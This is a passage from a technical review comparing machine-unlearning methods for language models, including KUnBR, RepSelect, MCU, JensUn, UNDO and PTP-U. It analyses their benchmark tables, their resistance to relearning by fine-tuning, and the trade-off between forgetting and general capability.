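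Guo and colleagues leave out two other parts of RWKU: MMLU, which they use as a forget set, and the test of neighbouring knowledge, such as whether a model that has forgotten Stephen King still knows who directed the film of *The Shining*. When Jin and colleagues applied NPO to all of Llama 3's weights, the score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 72.6, but reasoning fell only from 42.3 to 41.5 and MMLU from 65.7 to 64.8. KUnBR could have caused similar damage without it showing up in any of the four tests Guo and colleagues used. They also don't report retain-set accuracy, which Deeb and Roger used to compare methods at a similar level of damage.

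### KUnBR and the baselines

The capability results omit the name of the model tested and its scores before unlearning. The model is probably Llama 3 8B Instruct, because the scores are close to those Jin and colleagues measured for it. Zephyr's capability after KUnBR is unknown. The first row of each table below gives Jin and colleagues' scores for the original Llama model. These come from a different run, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

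The first table gives reasoning, then factual recall:

| Method | Random Birthdays | WMDP-Deduped | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Jin and colleagues) | 42.3 / 53.5 | 42.3 / 53.5 | 42.3 / 53.5 | 42.3 / 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.2 / 56.3 | 41.7 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 51.3 | 40.9 / 42.6 |
| Gradient difference | 40.6 / 55.7 | 40.2 / 50.2 | 41.0 / 42.6 | 41.9 / 42.9 |
| RMU | 36.4 / 40.5 | 40.1 / 53.5 | 40.1 / 56.4 | 25.8 / 49.2 |
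| Random incorrect answers | 39.5 / 56.1 | 1.2 / 56.2 | 1.6 / 57.0 | 1.4 / 56.0 |
| NPO | 39.8 / 54.3 | 5.9 / 52.8 | 0.0 / 41.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| KUnBR | 41.2 / 56.1 | 40.2 / 52.3 | 40.1 / 56.4 | 41.1 / 46.9 |

The second gives truthfulness, then fluency:

| Method | Random Birthdays | WMDP-Deduped | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Jin and colleagues) | 36.8 / 705.8 | 36.8 / 705.8 | 36.8 / 705.8 | 36.8 / 705.8 |
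| Gradient ascent | 36.8 / 706.2 | 34.8 / 707.8 | 35.6 / 708.8 | 34.8 / 695.6 |
| Gradient difference | 36.4 / 706.1 | 36.4 / 678.9 | 36.9 / 702.2 | 36.9 / 706.1 |
| RMU | 34.4 / 698.0 | 33.9 / 609.8 | 36.4 / 706.3 | 34.8 / 594.0 |
| Random incorrect answers | 36.8 / 705.9 | 35.6 / 681.6 | 35.0 / 686.1 | 34.8 / 680.5 |
| NPO | 36.8 / 703.7 | 37.7 / 690.0 | 35.0 / 657.9 | 29.6 / 42.5 |
| KUnBR | 36.6 / 706.7 | 35.2 / 703.1 | 36.4 / 706.3 | 36.2 / 708.8 |

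KUnBR scores 1 to 2 points below the original model on reasoning and up to 1.6 points below on truthfulness. Its factual recall scores range from 2.9 points above the original model's to 6.6 below, with the biggest loss after unlearning MMLU. The actual loss may be larger, because the original model might have scored about 56 on factual recall in this set-up. Most methods score about that after unlearning Random Birthdays, which should hardly affect factual recall.

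KUnBR scores within about a point of gradient difference on reasoning and truthfulness. Its factual recall is higher than gradient difference's on all four datasets, by 0.4 points on Random Birthdays, 2.1 on WMDP-Deduped, 4.0 on MMLU and 13.8 on Years.

Small gaps between scores could be noise. Guo and colleagues don't say how many questions they used, but even with the full benchmarks, the 95% margin of error for a single score would be about 3.3 points on TruthfulQA (817 questions) and about 1.2 points on Big-Bench-Hard.

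### The collapses in reasoning

Models unlearned with random incorrect answers or NPO keep their reasoning scores on Random Birthdays, but on the other three datasets their scores fall to between 0% and 5.9%. Guessing in the right format would score at least 22%, so the models must be failing to give answers that the test can recognise.

For random incorrect answers, the cause may be mostly a change in answer format. The model still scores 56 to 57 on factual recall, so it can read a question and answer it. Training on short false statements may have taught it to answer immediately, without reasoning first or adding the required closing phrase. This would make it less useful, but doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to reason.

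NPO did more serious damage on MMLU. Factual recall fell to zero and fluency to 42.5, as you would expect if the model kept repeating almost the same few words. It still scored 29.6% on TruthfulQA, where all the other scores fall between 33.9% and 37.7%, so this test barely separates a working model from one that can't write a sentence.

Guo and colleagues attribute both collapses to methods changing the model's output. But gradient ascent also changes the output, and its reasoning scores stay above 40%. Guo and colleagues trained NPO at more than five times KUnBR's learning rate and list no retain coefficient for it, so overly aggressive training may explain its collapse.

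These failures make KUnBR's forgetting results look better. On two datasets, the baseline with the lowest accuracy after relearning was a model with almost no reasoning score. The next table leaves out every baseline with a reasoning score below 30%:

| Dataset | Lowest remaining baseline after relearning | KUnBR | Gap | Gap with all baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | Random incorrect answers, 73.8 | 43.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
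| WMDP-Deduped | Gradient difference, 62.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| Years | Gradient ascent, 50.6 | 36.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| MMLU | Gradient difference, 57.6 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 10.8 |

### "Best in most tests" and two identical rows

Guo and colleagues write that KUnBR consistently achieves the best performance in most of the general ability tests, but it is best in three of the 16 comparisons (four tests for each of four datasets): reasoning and fluency after unlearning Random Birthdays, and fluency after unlearning MMLU. Gradient ascent is best or tied for best in five, and gradient difference in four.

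KUnBR has one of the two highest scores in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and it avoids the collapses seen with RMU, NPO and random incorrect answers. It seems to keep general capability about as well as gradient difference does, at least on these tests.

On Years, KUnBR and RMU have the same four scores: 40.1 for reasoning, 56.4 for factual recall, 36.4 for truthfulness and 706.3 for fluency. Two such different methods are very unlikely to match on all four by chance, so one row may be a copying error. Guo and colleagues kept both rows unchanged in the conference version.

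If so, the row looks more like KUnBR's, because its fluency is close to KUnBR's scores on the other datasets (703.1 to 708.8), whereas RMU scores between 594.0 and 698.0. But this is a guess. If the figures belong to RMU, KUnBR's capability after unlearning Years is unknown, and the 13.8-point gain in factual recall over gradient difference would disappear. On the other three datasets, the average gain is only 2.2 points.

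### How damage from separate blocks combines

Small losses in KUnBR's six separately re-trained blocks may multiply in the finished model. Suppose a piece of information that the model should keep passes through every block, and each re-trained block weakens it by 2%. The finished model then keeps

$$0.98^6 \approx 0.89,$$

or 89% of its strength. Each grafted model would show a loss of only 2%, but the assembled model loses 11%.

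The same multiplication also strengthens forgetting. In this example, each block leaves 60% of a feature that carries a forget-set fact:

| Re-trained blocks | Retained feature | Forget-set feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 92% | 13% |
| 6 | 89% | 5% |

Six mild changes can thus have a strong combined effect on the fact. But the cost grows in the same way. If each block keeps a share $r$ of the retained feature and $f$ of the forget-set feature, the total shares $R$ and $F$ after any number of blocks satisfy

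$$R = F^{\,\ln r / \ln f} .$$

Here the exponent is about 0.04. Adding blocks lowers $F$ and $R$ together along a fixed curve. More forgetting for the same damage would require more selective blocks, with a higher $r$ for a given $f$.

In practice, losses may not multiply across blocks. For example, if six blocks each add a sixth of a feature to the hidden state and each contribution becomes 2% weaker, the total falls by only 2%. Other changes could partly cancel each other out or interfere more severely.

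The published scores come from the assembled model, so they already include any compounding across blocks. Reasoning scores fall by at most about 2 points, which suggests that the default setting did little damage to broad skills. Dividing the model into smaller blocks could be riskier. If each of 24 single-layer blocks weakened a retained feature by 2%, the feature would fall to 62% of its original strength, although changing a single layer may weaken it less than changing a block of four.

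### A single point on the trade-off curve

Let $s$ be the strength of the training, $A(s)$ the accuracy on forgotten facts after the relearning test, and $C(s)$ the general capability. Each run gives one point $(A(s), C(s))$, and varying $s$ traces the trade-off curve between forgetting and general capability. For KUnBR, $s$ could be the number of re-trained blocks $K$, the learning rate, the retain coefficient or the number of epochs.

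Training harder usually moves a model along the curve, lowering both $A$ and $C$. A better method shifts the curve, so the model keeps more capability at the same level of forgetting. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes this shift as moving the Pareto frontier outward. The frontier is the set of results that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

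Several studies have traced such curves. *Unlearning That Lasts* varies the retain coefficient and also reports that a higher learning rate easily lowers forget accuracy but often breaks the model. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) records forgetting and utility after each of 20 epochs at several utility weights. Higher weights generally preserved more utility but weakened forgetting, and *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) reports the same pattern for a similar weight.

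Comparing unlearning methods at only one level of forgetting each can be misleading. For example, *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference lowered the forget-set score by 6.3 points and the retain-set score by 1.5, while NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. Gradient difference lowered the retain-set score less per point of forgetting, but it also caused much less forgetting. If training had continued until gradient difference matched NPO's forgetting, the retain-set score might have fallen just as much.

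Which method is best can also depend on how much damage is acceptable. In one comparison in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), a method called GRU leaked 38% of the forgotten material, while the proposed method, GraphSU, leaked 47%. But GRU's perplexity on the retain set was 79, compared with 3.3 for GraphSU. GraphSU leaked the least under every perplexity limit from 5 to 50, and GRU did so only when there was no limit.

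Guo and colleagues report one capability result per dataset for KUnBR. They tried twelve combinations of $M$ and $K$ on Years but published only the forgetting scores. In one run, they re-trained a single block of eight layers, and the model scored near chance after relearning. That setting could be better or worse than the default, depending on how much capability the model lost, which nobody has reported.

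KUnBR has the lowest accuracy after relearning on all four Llama datasets, so no baseline beats it on both forgetting and capability. Its scores on the four capability tests are close to gradient difference's, except that its factual recall is higher, and its accuracy after relearning is 24 to 36 points lower. KUnBR is therefore clearly better than gradient difference as Guo and colleagues tuned it. A single result per method doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap gradient difference would close at another setting, especially since its retain coefficient was ten times KUnBR's. Deeb and Roger's tests with larger allowed losses suggest that more damaging training wouldn't close the gap.

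The easiest way to start drawing the curve would be to run the capability tests on the twelve Years models, which would require no new unlearning if the weights still exist. A fuller comparison would train KUnBR and gradient difference at the same four retain coefficients, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with three random seeds each. At the speeds Guo and colleagues measured, these 24 runs would take about seven and a half hours on one GPU, not counting evaluation.

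Saving a copy after each epoch would add more points to each curve. Every copy would need the relearning test, the four capability tests, and a check on retain-set or neighbouring knowledge. The original model should go through the same capability tests. If KUnBR kept more capability than gradient difference at the same accuracy after relearning, re-insertion would have improved the tradeoff between unlearning and capability. It would only be another way to train harder if the two curves were the same.

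## Other ways to make forgetting last, and what they cost

KUnBR, TULIP and FOM-UL all change where the model is trained, but they target different layers. Other methods change the loss, the direction of each update or the starting weights. No published study appears to use KUnBR as a baseline, so nobody can yet rank these methods against it. But they are based on different explanations of why forgetting fails, and most of those explanations don't involve particular layers.

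### Changing the loss

JensUn, the method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL can grow without limit, but JSD never exceeds $\ln 2$.

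The choice matters most at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The absolute gradients at all the logits then add up to

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{JSD: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.001$ these are about 2 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at the start, because the model still matches the original, so nothing balances the large initial gradient of a KL loss. The JSD gradient starts small and never exceeds about 0.31.

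The main test uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails every paraphrase of the question. By this strict measure the original model knows 76% of the facts. The table also gives a quality score for general responses, where 0.5 means as good as the original model's:

| Method and unlearning steps | Quality | Facts known after unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
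|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 200 | 0.22 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference, 400 | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 200 | 0.37 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU, 400 | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After 200 unlearning steps, JensUn resists fine-tuning on the retain set no better than RMU. Another 200 steps give it an advantage without harming the model's responses. The 200-step model scored 57.7% on MMLU, down from 59.6%.

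None of this fine-tuning included forgotten facts, so it is a weaker attack than the relearning test. In a test closer to that one, a JensUn model that had forgotten 20 facts about Salem relearned up to ten of them, and at most one of the others came back. The main text gives no baseline for this result.

JensUn's explanation for poor unlearning is an imbalance between the forget and retain gradients, which doesn't involve layers. If anything, JensUn should fail under the cover-layer account, since it trains the whole model at once and rewards a stock refusal. Yoon and colleagues did find that refusals were easy to undo, but their retraining text shared its phrasing with the forgotten answers.

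*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents JensUn++, a successor to JensUn. One of JensUn's faults was that a model could start a refusal and then continue with something else. Asked about Britney Spears, one model began with "No" and continued with "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". JensUn++ changes the refusal loss to prevent this, adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training, and pairs forget questions with retain questions more carefully.

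They also built a new benchmark, SUITE, which asks about each forgotten fact directly, in reverse and through indirect clues. Its training data includes retain questions that resemble the forget questions in subject, wording or form. The next table gives the share of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still knew, followed by its accuracy on retain questions:

| Method | Trained on the earlier benchmark's data | Trained on SUITE |
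|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% / 51.1% | 100% / 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% / 23.8% | 4% / 45.2% |
| RMU | 100% / 46.9% | 100% / 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% / 45.7% | 0% / 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% / 47.1% | 0% / 50.5% |

The gap between 12% and 4% is only two facts. Better training data helped gradient difference far more than the new algorithm helped JensUn. These scores were taken before any relearning, so they measure how far the forgetting extends to new questions, not how long it lasts.

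### Changing the direction of the update

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that forgetting is easy to undo because unlearning changes the weights in the wrong directions. They collected the inputs to the MLPs on forget-set text and computed their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components for hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. These strong components correspond to common words such as "virus" and "the", while weaker ones correspond to niche facts.

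They then measured how much of each weight change fell in the top 50 of the 400 strongest components. A change spread evenly over all 400 would score 12.5%. These are the shares in four layers of Llama-3.2-3B:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attack | 17% | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Gradient difference | 37% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| NPO | 28% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
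| RepSelect | 11% | 12% | 11% | 11% |

Ordinary unlearning and the attack concentrate on the same few directions, which would explain why the attack reverses the unlearning so easily. These directions also carry retained knowledge, so changing them harms the model's other abilities. The overlap appears at every depth, so this explanation doesn't depend on cover layers. Depth may have some effect in Qwen3-8B, where gradient difference's share rises from 28% in the first layer to 84% in the last.

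RepSelect avoids the shared directions as follows:

1. Train a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter) on the forget set, so that the model expresses the unwanted knowledge as fully as possible.
2. For each MLP weight matrix, add up the gradients from the whole forget set without changing any weights.
3. Split this total into components, using singular value decomposition, and find the strongest 512.
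4. Shrink each of these components by the factor $\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is its strength and $\sigma_{\min}$ is that of the weakest of the 512. Do this once for the MLP's inputs and once for its outputs.
5. Discard the adapter and update the original weights once with the filtered gradient.

A component that starts with strength $\sigma_i$ ends with strength $\sigma_{\min}^2/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the starting strength of the weakest component. If three components start at 100, 10 and 1, they end at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest becomes the weakest.

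Sondej and colleagues let each method change a model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a KL divergence of at most 0.01. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model for ten epochs on half of the forgotten WMDP biology facts. The score is the highest probability per token that the model gave to the right answers about the other half.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% after NPO and 3.8% after RepSelect. It was 15.6% after NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to make unlearning withstand small weight changes. RepSelect lowered the MMLU score only from 64.0% to 63.8%. An attacker who trained only in the weaker directions, where RepSelect makes most of its changes, did worse than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

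Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline. That ratio partly reflects how little the baselines could forget within the limit. For example, NPO had only brought the biology score down to 13.7% before the attack. But loosening the limit didn't help them much. Even at 0.3, every baseline stayed above 11%, whereas RepSelect reached 0.5%. That extra forgetting came with a large drop in MMLU, from 71.3% to 49.4% (on a different scoring run from the one above). KUnBR lacks this kind of trade-off curve.

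### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by tracking hidden states. In a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the share of a change that relearning reverses along a component with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{share recovered} \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T},$$

where $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

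Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average hidden state and the top components before computing the forget loss. The loss then responds only to what remains. They combined it with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction, and with an earlier gradient filter by Sondej and Yang. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with forget accuracy before and after the relearning test:

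| Method | Years | MMLU | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 60.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 |
| With MCU | 29.0 → 49.5 | 61.5 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 |
| With the gradient filter | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.6 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
| With both | 25.9 → 30.9 | 63.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gradient filter. MCU alone lowers accuracy after relearning by only one or two points, and adding it to the filter lowers accuracy three to nine points further than the filter does alone.

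A control experiment suggests that the choice of directions matters. On WMDP's computer security questions, the filter alone left accuracy at 37.2% after relearning. Removing the top 32 directions lowered this to 31.6%, but removing 32 random ones left it at 37.6%. MMLU scores were nearly the same in all three cases.

### Layers or directions?

The cover-layer account and the shared-representation account predict different results when only some blocks are trained. If cover layers are the problem, training a block with gradient difference should produce lasting forgetting once the block has original layers around it. If shared directions are the problem, gradient difference should again change mostly those directions, and relearning should undo the change whatever layers surround the block.

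KUnBR's results favour the first prediction. Its loss has the same form as the gradient difference baseline's, but its accuracy after relearning is 24 to 36 points lower on Llama. Shared representations alone don't explain this difference unless re-insertion also changes the direction of the updates, which it might, because each block receives different inputs in the grafted model.

In RepSelect's ablation, by contrast, original surroundings were not enough. RepSelect makes a single update using gradients computed before any unlearning, when no cover layer can exist. Without the filter, the same procedure failed to unlearn within the limit on side effects, measured on Wikipedia text, although KUnBR had no such strict limit.

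Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning runs produced more forgetting at first but less resistance to relearning, which fits the cover-layer account better. They suspected that later updates are less durable than earlier ones. Cover layers could be the reason, because later gradients pass back through layers that unlearning has already changed. Alternatively, the later updates might just push further in directions that relearning easily reverses.

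Measuring how much of KUnBR's weight change falls in the top 50 components would help show why re-insertion works. If the share is much lower than for gradient difference, re-insertion may work by changing the direction of the update. A fuller experiment would train the same six blocks with and without re-insertion, and with and without RepSelect's filter. The filter should help with or without re-insertion if directions matter, and re-insertion should help with or without the filter if the surrounding layers matter.

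### Building a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, attribute the failure to the weights that unlearning starts from. They trained a small language model (100 million weights) on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two "students" to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

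Both students closely matched the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other, which learned about as fast as the English-only model. Training a model to give the right outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed, even when those outputs come from a model that never had it. This fits the idea of hidden knowledge but doesn't show which layers or directions contain it.

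Training a new model to imitate another is called distillation. Distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised one also made forgetting more durable, but it means training a whole model again. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version, UNDO, which first damages a copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

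where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. It then repairs the copy by training it to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on unlabelled text. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual strength. RELOAD also damages and repairs a model, but it has to pick the right weights. UNDO damages every layer, so it would weaken both the hidden knowledge and any layers that cover it.

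The more UNDO damaged a model, the longer the forgetting lasted and the more computing power the repair took. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining took. That second model was never trained on the material, so it also serves as a control that KUnBR's tests lack.

The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. The researchers shrank all its weights by a quarter and added no noise. This slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and computer security material, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training corpus.

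KUnBR took 17 minutes on one GPU, while the strongest form of UNDO needs most of a pretraining run. UNDO adds little compute only for developers who already plan to distil their model, for instance to make it cheaper to run.

### Limiting side effects

Two methods from late 2026 focus on protecting the model's other abilities. The first, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, inserts an adapter after the MLP in several middle layers. The adapter is a matrix $U$ that initially leaves the MLP's output unchanged. If the columns of $H_R$ are the MLP outputs on retain-set text, the method allows only changes that satisfy

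$$\Delta U\, H_R \approx 0 .$$

Such changes lie approximately in the null space of the retained knowledge, so they barely affect the retain-set outputs. Within this space, the method pushes forget-set outputs towards the opposite of vectors that would make the original answers more likely. A formula gives the best change without a training loop.

On Zephyr-7B, the adapters lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5% to 37.0%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%. RMU did worse on both in the same study, with 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU. However, Li and colleagues' own RMU version of Zephyr scored 31.2% on biology and 57.1% on MMLU. The two studies' MMLU figures may cover different subjects, but the biology scores suggest that the RMU baseline in the first study was weak.

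The study doesn't test relearning, and its design gives little reason to expect deep forgetting. The original weights stay frozen, so the adapters are in effect deliberate cover layers. Anyone with the weights can delete the adapters to recover the original model.

One experiment offers evidence about where a cover can form. With Phi-1.5B and TOFU, adapters in the middle layers reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the answers it was meant to forget from 0.95 to 0.32, but adapters in the last six layers reduced it only to 0.66. Guo and colleagues also got poor results when they trained only the last two layers.

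The second method, PTP-U, comes from *Not Every Change Is Necessary*. It is based on the idea that some of the changes unlearning makes, called recoverable drift, aren't needed for forgetting. PTP-U first edits the weights until the model has forgotten enough, then trains the model back towards the original model's behaviour on unrelated text. It rejects any step that brings a forgotten fact back above a fixed threshold.

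For each fact $u$, let $S_u$ be the average log-probability per token of the answer after a question about the fact, minus the same average after a similar question that doesn't ask for it. The threshold is

$$S_u(\theta) \le S_u(\theta_0) - \ln 2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. This requires the question to raise the answer's probability per token by only half as large a factor as before. A one-word answer could fall from 90% to 45% and meet the requirement.

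The measured forgetting was much stronger than this minimum. On Llama-2-7B, PTP-U reduced overlap with the text of the Harry Potter books from 98.7% to 6.3%, while MMLU fell from 46.4% to 43.3%. The competing method with the lowest overlap reached 9.7% and lowered MMLU to 37.6%. The study also reports resistance to relearning, but these figures are from before any relearning attack.

PTP-U could supply the joint repair that KUnBR's assembled model never gets. But PTP-U's threshold depends only on the model's answers, and Lee, Foote and colleagues' two student models differed greatly in what knowledge they retained even though their outputs were nearly the same. A repair step could therefore undo real removal, leaving the knowledge only suppressed, without crossing the threshold. So the relearning test would have to come after the repair.

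### Which comparisons are fair

Each of the following rankings comes from a single study. RepSelect beats gradient difference, NPO and RMU after relearning when the methods disrupt Wikipedia text equally. MCU outperforms the gradient filter it builds on. JensUn resists fine-tuning on unrelated data better than gradient difference and RMU, and KUnBR beats the version of gradient difference that Guo and colleagues tuned.

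KUnBR's and MCU's results on Years are hard to compare, although the datasets have the same name. KUnBR ends at 36.0% with Llama, and MCU with the gradient filter ends at 30.9%. The attacks may have been similarly strong, since RMU ended at 68.3% in the KUnBR study and 64.3% in the MCU study. But Guo and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and counted correct choices, while Xiao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and averaged probabilities. The five-point gap is also well within the sampling error for KUnBR's single run.

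The other scores are less comparable. JensUn allows the model many attempts at each question when counting known facts, RepSelect reports a probability per token, and many of UNDO's tests measure how quickly a model learns Korean or multiplication. Gradient difference can't serve as a common baseline, even though most of these studies include it, because its results depend so much on tuning and training data.

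A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU, about as long as a KUnBR run, so comparing them directly would take little compute. Running both on the same model, with the same limit on disruption and the same relearning attack, would give the first fair ranking of re-insertion against a method that changes the direction of the update.
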